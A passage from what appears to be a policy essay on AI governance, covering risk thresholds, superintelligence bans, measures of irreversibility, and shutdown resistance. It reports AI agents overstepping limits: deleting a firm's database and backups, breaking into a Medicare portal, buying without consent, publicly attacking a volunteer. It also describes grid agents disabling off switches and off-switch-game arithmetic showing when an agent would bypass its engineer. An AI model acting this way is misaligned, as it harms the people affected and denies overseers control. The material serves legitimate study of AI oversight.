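The analogy also has a physical basis that AI lacks. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. No known ability of an AI model has the same fixed relation to catastrophe. The closest equivalent is computing hardware. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and auditors can count them. But the lawyer dismisses limits on compute as a blunt measure that companies' own lawyers would find ways around. The objection to bluntness also applies to a limit in kilograms, which is a limit on an input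 too. That limit works for bombs because the amount of material a bomb needs stays roughly constant, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

Aguirre would use precise definitions only for developments that governments want to prohibit outright, above all a runaway process leading to superintelligence. Aguirre thinks existing general-purpose systems have too many grey areas for such definitions and need strong institutions to manage them.

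### Limiting the probability of harm

A rule can also act early if it limits the chance of an outcome. Such a limit is a risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues consider ideal in theory. For example, a regulator might set a maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. Because that chance exists before any damage occurs, the regulator could enforce the limit in time to prevent harm.

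Other industries already set limits on the risk of harm. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Regulators have to decide what a limit covers as well as how high it is. For rocket launches, American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for the three combined, which is about the same total. By the same logic, a limit that covered only AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to be stricter than one that covered every route to catastrophe.

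Koessler and colleagues see three advantages. A company that commits to a limit in advance can't look at its results and then decide they are acceptable. If the limits for different dangers use the same unit, such as expected deaths, companies can spend their safety budgets where they prevent the most harm. And the regulator doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

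Acting before the harm happens requires an estimate of its probability, and experts can disagree about that estimate enough to change the decision. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance that a model enables a biological attack, and splits the attack into five stages, each of which the attackers must complete. One expert thinks they have a 10% chance at each stage, provided they have completed the earlier ones. A second expert thinks the chance is 20%. Their totals are 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 3,000, so the first expert would approve the model and the second would block it. Their factor-of-2 disagreement at each stage compounds to a factor of 32 over the five stages, and neither has much data on how often real attackers succeed with an AI's help.

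A company that wants to release its model has a reason to hire the first expert. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify the estimates or require outside assessors, and that different people could estimate each stage. These measures would make it harder for the company to manipulate the total, but they wouldn't supply the missing data. Regulators can never check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases.

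Risk thresholds answer the objection about timing, but the risk estimates are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues want the thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. If a model exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. Those responses seem about right for such uncertain evidence, but it would be a poor basis for ordering a company to stop, because the company could find an equally qualified expert whose estimate was 32 times lower.

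### Loss of control as the earlier event

If an AI system ever caused human extinction, people would presumably have lost control of it first, so a law could treat loss of control as the precursor. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations supported at its launch in September 2025, is close to this position. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety as saying that "the goal is not to react after a major incident occurs" but to prevent risks that may be irreversible. The organisers emphasised the loss of meaningful human control rather than extinction, partly because they thought most heads of state wouldn't sign a text about extinction.

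An agreement by that deadline looks unlikely. In September 2026, President Trump again told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Whether loss of control can trigger a law early enough to prevent harm depends on how the law defines it. Under the narrow definition that Bengio and colleagues use, people have lost control only when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible, so a law with that trigger would take effect at about the time it could no longer help. Under a loose definition, one ignored stop command would be enough. Officials would get plenty of warning, but they would also receive reports of trivial incidents, such as a chatbot arguing with a user who wants to end the session.

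A graded rule could avoid both problems. It might require a report when a system with real permissions ignores a stop command, and allow a regulator to restrict the system after repeated failures or one that took days to contain. The levels of severity and persistence that Stix and colleagues proposed would suit such a rule. But it would cover only loss of control, which is one route to permanent harm. It would not cover a terrorist who uses an obedient model to design a pathogen.

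### Reporting rules that wait for harm

Existing laws mostly act later than this, even when they only require a report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and then tried it on ten documented incidents. An assessor would work through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
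2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates the incident at once, whether or not it has caused harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
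5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Of the ten incidents, five met the criteria for escalation, two met those for a lower-level alert and three required no international response. The five were a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, a flood of sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two cases of Russian disinformation. One of the last three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which did not qualify because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

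Only one incident was classified as loss of control. A coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The incident qualified for an alert but not for escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it was hard to tell whether the agent had escaped anyone's control or was doing what its operator wanted. To apply a trigger based on loss of control, someone has to be able to determine which of these happened.

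Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with existing law and found that most reporting duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only after harm is confirmed. The one clear exception they identify is SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers to get round controls. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter than the Act because signatories must report a model that copies out its own weights.

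Waiting for confirmed harm is especially a problem when nobody can see the whole chain of events. A developer may discover that thieves have copied its model's weights, but it can't know what they do with them. A hospital that treats the victims of an attack a year later won't know about the theft. A rule that requires confirmed harm might then never take effect, even after people had died. Gomez and colleagues call for earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The World Health Organization's regulations already require countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

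The study is small, and the researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and applied them, with no independent list of which incidents deserved escalation. Its result of five out of ten is therefore not a detection rate. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. Their finding about the EU and California is firmer because it comes from the wording of the laws.

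The researchers also describe harms where no single event could trigger action by regulators. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that counted as an incident, the rule would be triggered constantly and couldn't help regulators decide when to act. The researchers propose that regulators act when the rate rises unusually, much as banks accept a certain level of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it. Some harm will already have occurred by then, but regulators can still act before it gets much worse.

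### Forbidding superintelligence until people can control it

Other proposals start with a prohibition and require developers to pass a test before it is lifted. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the statement appeared in October 2025 with signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

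The ban on superintelligence makes controllability a condition for permission, so this outcome criterion can be applied before a disaster. If scientists can't tell whether a superintelligent system would remain under control, the ban continues. This fully answers the objection that outcome-based rules act too late, but it doesn't solve the problem of defining superintelligence before training.

By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two ways a system can count as superintelligent. The first is that it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it has "sufficient capabilities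 to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The first part sets the bar well below the statement's, since matching people across a broad range of tasks is much easier than outperforming everyone at nearly everything. The second part describes a catastrophic outcome but bans the ability to cause it, so it could apply before the harm happens. However, no laboratory could safely run a realistic test of whether a system can disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence.

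The bill also follows the lawyer's advice by naming precursors. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The subheading of Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a strong objection to the current list. Deception is a particularly poor dividing line, because a chatbot that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive. Legislators could apply the ban only above a higher level of each ability, but they would then need a test for that level, a problem AI companies already have with their own thresholds.

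The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The argument from option value supports Marcus's objection to permanence, since people could not act on what they learn under a permanent ban without passing a new law.

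The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty with a much more measurable trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

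This proposal is the closest of these to the nuclear rules, and it is clear enough for an inspector to enforce. It is that clear because it prohibits a great deal. The limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much computation as the limit allows. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

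### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a precursor that concerns how people use a system. Osogami argues that training compute is a poor guide to the danger of an agent that does much of its reasoning after training. Regulators also can't observe everything the agent might affect, but they can count its actions. Developers would bar the agent from actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger would come from long sequences of actions that are each harmless.

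The simplest version of the rule limits how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in, and raises that limit one action at a time. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of, say, 99 actions carries very low risk, the limit becomes 100. If long experience shows that sequences of 100 are also very safe, it rises to 101. A developer would submit a list of the actions its agent may take, the maximum number it may take alone, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomous AI.

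*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain why the number of actions matters. If each action has an independent probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a million, the risk is about 0.1% over a thousand actions and about 63% over a million. An organisation that looks only at its agents' error rate could miss this increase.

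The same formula also shows a weakness in Osogami's rule. A thousand agents that each stop after a thousand actions take a million actions in total, so the overall risk is again about 63% unless the people checking on them catch some of the problems. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that affect each other by chance. It is also unclear which actions should count towards the limit and how to guarantee that an agent stops at the limit. One suggestion is to build the limit into the agent's own objective, but this would do little to reassure people who worry about agents resisting shutdown.

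Counting actions works best against harm that develops gradually, since each pause gives someone a chance to notice it. It is much less effective against sudden harm. PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds, and no plausible limit on the length of a task would have prevented that. Osogami's proposal is meant to prevent extinction and global catastrophe, so missing a case like this doesn't defeat its purpose. But a regulator who cared about ordinary irreversible losses would need a separate rule for single destructive actions.

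### Requiring approval for irreversible actions

Such a rule could require a person's approval for any irreversible action, whatever model proposes it. Shu and Wei argue for this as part of a wider theory of safety. They think nobody will ever prove that an advanced AI system always behaves correctly, and that nobody needs to, provided the system can't release irreversible power by itself. They set three conditions:

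- The AI has no authority over irreversible decisions. Their examples include using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing software that spreads itself.
- It doesn't directly control critical resources, such as weapons, energy systems, computing clusters or privileged passwords.
- Its power to expand its own permissions and abilities grows no faster than a fixed rate, unless outsiders approve.

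Shu and Wei present a theorem that people will remain in control if these conditions always hold. They measure a decision-maker's control by multiplying four quantities: how many decisions it makes in a given time, their average impact, how widely they take effect, and the share that take effect without anyone substantively reversing them. According to the theorem, an AI system's control, measured this way, will always stay below that of the most powerful human institution.

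The conditions don't guarantee this. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 small, reversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and 90% of them take effect without anyone reversing them. Its total is 9,000. The company's board makes 10 decisions a day with an impact of 100 each, for a total of 1,000, and every decision takes effect in one place. The AI has no authority over anything irreversible, controls no critical resources and isn't expanding, yet by this measure it has nine times as much control as the board. This is possible because the proof sets no minimum for the human side. The third condition limits only the rate of growth, so a power that grows slowly can still become as large as you like, given enough time.

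Shu and Wei's proof partly avoids the first problem because its conclusion covers only decisions that matter for human control. The first condition denies the AI any authority over irreversible decisions in that domain, so the theorem shows little more than that people will make those decisions if AI systems aren't allowed to. That is a reasonable policy aim, but the mathematics adds nothing to the case for it.

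Whether the rule can act before the harm happens depends largely on whether anyone can list the irreversible decisions in advance. Shu and Wei define them as decisions that would be very costly to reverse. This definition fits their examples well but is harder to apply to everyday commands. Deleting a storage volume is routine if there is a copy elsewhere, but disastrous if the only backups are on the same volume, as they were at PocketOS. A company would have to either require approval for every deletion or always know the state of its backups.

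The approval must also be genuine. Shu and Wei warn that people who only sign off on a machine's decisions, under time pressure and with little information, haven't really kept control. They expect companies to reach this point through a series of sensible steps, automating first recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions. Each step saves money, and control is lost too gradually to notice. An employee who approves 300 requests a day will probably approve the one that deletes the backups. A rule that requires approval for only a few kinds of action is therefore likely to work better than one that requires it for hundreds, even though it will miss some dangerous ones.

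Although the theorem is weak, this is the most practical of these rules for ordinary systems because it applies before the harm, needs no estimate of probability, and covers agents of any ability. A delay can sometimes replace a person's judgment. For instance, PocketOS's cloud provider delays deletions by 48 hours, so customers can catch a mistake even if no one noticed it when the command was given.

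The rule's protection depends on software that the agent can't alter. If only an engineer has the password needed to delete a backup, the agent has to ask the engineer. But an agent skilled enough to steal the password can delete the backup without asking, so a company still has to measure how well its agent can break into computer systems.

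## Can irreversibility be defined precisely enough to measure?

A company that wants a person to approve every irreversible action must first decide which actions those are. Asking whether anyone can restore an equivalent state, in time and at a feasible cost, leaves four choices open, and the verdict on the PocketOS deletion depends on how one makes them:

- **Restored to what state?** An old backup might be enough to get a rental platform working again, but it would lack the newest bookings.
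- **By when?** The cloud provider recovered the data after some days. The loss was irreversible by a one-day deadline and reversible by a one-month deadline.
- **At what cost?** Staff might be able to rebuild a lost database by hand from emails and payment records, but the work could cost more than the records are worth.
- **By whom?** The founder couldn't bring the data back. The cloud provider could.

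### A formula for lost options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, had to make these choices explicit because a reward is a number. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts from an agent that must cross a room quickly with a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on speed, the agent will walk into the vase. The researchers wanted to discourage such damage without listing every object in the room. They also couldn't forbid all irreversible actions, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

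Their solution was to subtract a penalty from the reward. If the designer sets the penalty at the right strength, it outweighs the few seconds that the agent saves by breaking the vase but not the value of the omelette. The penalty is based on relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach. One calculates it as follows:

1. Define the reachability of a state as γᴺ, where *N* is the smallest number of steps needed to get there and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, the current state has a reachability of 1, a state one step away has 0.9, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. (If chance plays a part, one takes the expected value under the agent's best strategy.)
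2. Choose a baseline, which is the state to compare the current one with.
3. For each possible state, subtract its reachability now from its reachability at the baseline. If the state has become easier to reach, count 0.
4. Average the results over all *n* states.

In symbols, the score is (1/*n*) × Σ max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(now; *s*), 0), where the sum runs over every state *s*.

Suppose a database can be live, offline or deleted. Taking it offline, bringing it back and deleting it each take one step, and engineers can delete it only while it is live. The baseline is the live state and the discount is 0.9.

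| State now | Lost access to "live" | Lost access to "offline" | Lost access to "deleted" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Deleted, no backup | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Deleted, with a backup that takes five steps to restore | 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 | 0.9 − 0.53 = 0.37 | 0 | 0.26 |

The ranking is sensible. The backup cuts the score for deletion by more than half, although the agent and its command are the same. But the exact figures depend on small assumptions. If engineers could delete an offline database directly, taking it offline would score 0.03 instead of 0.06.

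The discount acts as a soft deadline for recovery. With a discount of 0.99, later recovery counts for almost as much as immediate recovery, so deletion with a backup scores only 0.03, compared with 0.66 without one. With no discount, any loss the agent could eventually repair scores 0. Somebody has to choose the discount, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

The formula handles cost less well. It counts steps but ignores how much each one costs, which Krakovna and colleagues list as future work. It also covers only what the agent could bring about. At PocketOS, the agent could not recover the data but the cloud provider could, so the deletion would score 0.63 or much lower depending on whether the model of the environment included the provider.

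### One vase or a hundred

Relative reachability replaced a simpler measure based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. The simpler measure gives the maximum penalty of 1 to any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both in small simulated grids. In one, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. The short route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a longer route left it movable. Even on the longer route, the agent couldn't restore the exact starting position, so the simpler measure penalised both routes equally and the agent took the short one. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

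The new measure is still not very sensitive to scale. Suppose a firm has a hundred databases, each either live or permanently gone, and there is no discount. Deleting one makes half of the possible combinations unreachable, so it scores 0.5. Deleting two scores 0.75 and deleting ten scores 0.999. Deleting the remaining ninety adds only another thousandth, so an agent that had already deleted ten would have almost no reason to spare the rest.

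Averaging over all states also gives each state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using different weights, which an agent could learn from human feedback. If the firm cares only about having the database live, the scores become 0.10 for offline, 1 for deleted and 0.41 for deleted with a backup. These scores are more useful to the firm, but the weights depend on what people value, as with the trout in the dammed river.

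### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline causes problems even in very simple settings. The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In another of the simulated grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. An agent of this kind on a company's servers might stop an engineer from deleting old files.

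The next option is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This removes the reason to interfere with the sushi. But when the researchers rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from the belt, some versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

The method that worked best compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and projected both cases forward so that delayed damage counted. It has a gap when doing nothing would be disastrous. For example, if an agent driving along a winding road stops steering, the car will crash. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty.

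A low score doesn't guarantee that people can stop the agent. In one test, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the task early. Agents disabled the switch when the penalty used the do-nothing baseline and applied only to making states harder to reach.

The main rival measure is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and others proposed. It replaces the list of states with a list of goals, and averages how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal changes. Deleting the database would make it harder to answer customers' queries and easier to free up disk space, and the usual version counts both changes as impact. Agents with this version left the off switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' test. But penalising gains as well as losses can discourage an agent from making useful changes.

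### From grids to societies

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires the distance between every pair of states. Ten systems that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states and about a million pairs, while twenty have about a million states and about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation isn't practical beyond simple grids, and suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

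Sampling might make the measure usable for a company's servers, but it wouldn't help much with a society, because nobody can list the states a country could be in or simulate what would have happened without a particular AI system. Choosing a few "representative" states, such as one with a trusted press or one with full employment, means deciding which losses matter before measuring them.

Developers can instead give an agent a list of actions that need permission. OpenAI trained Operator, its 2025 agent, to ask for the user's consent before irreversible actions such as buying goods or sending emails. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which, despite this training, Operator made a purchase without asking after a user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

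A list is easy to understand and needs no model of the world. But it classifies actions by type, so a refundable purchase needs the same permission as a nonrefundable one.

### Working again, within a set time

Writers on AI governance have looked for definitions that don't require mapping every possible state. *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint comparing regulatory frameworks from the EU, the US, the UK and the OECD, calls a harm effectively irreversible if "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". Functional equivalence is a sensible standard for restoration, because a rebuilt database needn't be identical to the lost one as long as the business can use it in the same way.

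The time limit is much vaguer, because the definition gives no number of years. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher, who loses their job and finds a comparable one six years later. The harm is irreversible if the limit is a four-year parliamentary term, but reversible if it is a working life. The definition also leaves open who must be able to repair the harm. The chatbot's developer can correct its output, but only employers and neighbours can restore the teacher's reputation.

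The preprint is more specific about what should follow from the classification:

| Kind of harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| A product causes harm that people can repair | Ordinary remedies after the event |
| A product causes irreversible harm to a limited group | Strict liability, so the company pays even if it wasn't at fault |
| A product causes irreversible harm across society | Precautions built into the system beforehand |
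| A system works as intended and displaces workers | Economic policy to help them |

One false accusation would probably belong in the second row, and a flood of synthetic misinformation in the third. The proposed precautions include human oversight that leaves a record, tools for tracing where content came from, and features that slow users down before they rely on an answer. These precautions make the vague time limit a more serious problem, because changing it from four years to ten could change which rules a company has to follow.

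### Stopping a harm and undoing it

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control as deviation, bounded or strict, using two axes, one of which is persistence. By persistence they mean whether a harm can be interrupted, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, rather than whether it can be reversed, so their grades don't measure irreversibility. The PocketOS deletion was over in nine seconds, leaving nothing to interrupt, so it would have been low on persistence even if the data had been lost forever.

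The grades come from a review of 130 works on AI risk. The researchers found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and 12 of these had enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. They converted these estimates from dollars to a logarithmic scale of 0 to 100, with $550 trillion at the top. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points, so $1 billion scores 61 and $10 billion scores 68.

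Deviation ends at 62, or about $1.4 billion. That amount is adjusted for inflation from the threshold US security agencies used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national-level event. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it. Eight were bounded, and the four strict ones all ended in human extinction.

The money estimates make severity reasonably concrete, but they don't measure persistence. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. They argue that harms which take longer to stop generally cost more, which is plausible on average. But the graph can't distinguish an attack that destroys $2 billion of equipment in a minute from one that does $2 billion of damage over five years, and the two call for very different responses. Recording the hours or days until someone contained the harm would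 be a simple improvement.

### Four layers of reversal

Gomez and colleagues treat reversal as a series of separate tasks. The test for irreversible damage in their escalation criteria has four layers, which they name only briefly but which one can read as four questions:

1. **Containment:** has the harm stopped spreading?
2. **Control:** can the people responsible direct or stop the system again?
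3. **Technical state:** are the affected computers and data back in working order?
4. **Society:** have the affected people and institutions recovered?

A review of other fields found that health, cybersecurity and finance all consider irreversibility when deciding whether to escalate an incident, while no existing AI framework used it as a criterion in its own right. Assessing irreversibility separately for each layer is better than using a single label, because an incident can be easy to reverse in one layer and impossible to reverse in another.

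### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, containment fails once someone who won't delete the file has downloaded it. In the control layer, the result depends on whether an assessor considers each copy separately or all of them together, because whoever downloaded a copy can stop it but nobody can stop every copy.

At the technical layer, assessors might disagree about whether publishing a model file is irreversible. One might record no damage because publication breaks nothing. Another might say that nobody can restore the original state, in which outsiders didn't have the model.

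Whether a model's release changes society permanently depends on what people do with the model and on which baseline the assessor chooses. Compared with the day before publication, the change is permanent. But if another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, the release gives the public only six extra months of access to that level of ability, compared with what would have happened without it. After that, the release makes little further difference, unless somebody used those months to do something permanent, such as creating a new pathogen.

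A further gap is that Gomez and colleagues' rule of immediate escalation covers weights that leave without authorisation but doesn't mention deliberate publication. Publication is no easier to contain, and may be harder, since a thief might keep the file private. They leave intent out of their criteria on the grounds that an assessor doesn't need it to decide whether to escalate and can rarely establish it in time. By that reasoning, a government that would treat the theft of a dangerous model as an emergency should be just as worried about its publication. Neither matters much for a weak model, which is why the layers need a separate test of severity.

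### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, OpenAI was using an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. The agent then got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

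OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs, but didn't email Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff didn't notice the email for another day and a half. According to the email, the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it had seen personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as later saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

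Some of the facts are still disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The files the agent wrote could have been chart images of the kind the portal had generated on request for years. This may explain how the agent got in, but it doesn't fit well with OpenAI's account, which describes a test file and instructions that the server carried out. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

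| Layer | Case that the breach was reversible | Case that it wasn't, or not fully |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | OpenAI found no sign of continuing access | The weakness stayed open for almost three months, and others could have used it |
| Control | Nothing suggests that the agent resisted being stopped | OpenAI took weeks to notice what the agent had done, so nobody was in a position to stop it |
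| Technical state | Staff can delete the test file, fix the flaw and change the settings | Nobody can prove that every copy of the non-public data is gone |
| Society | Patients apparently lost nothing | Public trust may have suffered, and the government is changing the law |

The technical layer shows why functional equivalence is useful. Nobody can make OpenAI's agent "unread" a settings file, but Services Australia can make the old settings useless by changing them. If the agent had copied patients' diagnoses, no such repair would be possible, because patients can't change their medical histories. Both breaches could have used the same method and required the same ability, but only the second would have been irreversible.

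Control is harder to judge. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models accessing Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. OpenAI had arguably lost control if control means being able to direct a model reliably, as in the EU's Code of Practice, but it hadn't come close if loss of control requires that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible. An assessor must therefore decide whether anyone lost control before asking whether it was restored.

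An assessor would have the most trouble measuring the effect on society. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. These may last for decades, but many people would call them an improvement. The assessor would have to separate lasting damage from a lasting response to it. There is also no agreed way to measure how much less Australians trust Medicare's computers, or for how long.

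All of these judgments also rely heavily on OpenAI's account. An OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't reported it (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). The government published 18 recommendations from its own review in November but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the claim about what the agent copied, which matters most for reversibility.

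### Where a precise definition is possible

Two careful assessors could agree on everything that happened at the portal and still disagree about whether the effects were irreversible, because one compares its current state with its state the day before the breach and the other asks whether it works as well as it used to. Settling the four choices before an incident would prevent much of this disagreement, which more evidence wouldn't resolve.

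Irreversibility can be defined precisely enough to measure in a single technical system. A firm could count a deletion as reversible if its own staff can restore all customer records up to the previous hour, within one working day, for less than $20,000. It can test this by deleting a copy of the database and timing the recovery. The figures are arbitrary, but everyone knows them in advance, and a firm that fails the test learns that its AI agent shouldn't have permission to delete the database.

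Nobody can run such a drill on public trust or a labour market. A regulator concerned about these harms would do better to name specific events that are very hard to reverse, such as a dangerous model's weights leaving the developer's systems or an agent copying identifiable medical records. An official can usually establish whether such an event has happened without scoring the state of society before and after.

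## What do tests and incidents show about AI systems resisting shutdown?

Whether a system stopped when told to is usually verifiable, unlike the state of public trust. Researchers can also stage the situation thousands of times, so shutdown resistance is the outcome criterion with the most test data. But the results depend heavily on the wording of the order to stop.

An AI system may avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't finish its task while it is off. Staying on helps with almost any task, so AI researchers call it an instrumentally convergent goal. This doesn't mean that a system will put staying on first. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want.

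### The off-switch game and the shutdown problem

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to benefit a human but is unsure which actions would. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the server agent is deciding whether to delete an old disk. It estimates a 90% chance that deletion would help the engineers, a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance that the disk holds the only copy of something important, a loss of 50. Deleting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the engineer always knows whether the deletion would be harmful, proposing it and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the engineer will stop a harmful deletion. The agent does best not to disable its off switch, for the same reason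 that the developer in the release decision did best to wait for a year of testing.

This conclusion holds only if the engineer is fairly reliable and the agent is uncertain whether the deletion will help. If the engineer makes the wrong call with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 14*e*, so the agent should bypass an engineer who is wrong more than about 36% of the time. An agent that is sure the deletion will help gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the engineer ever makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

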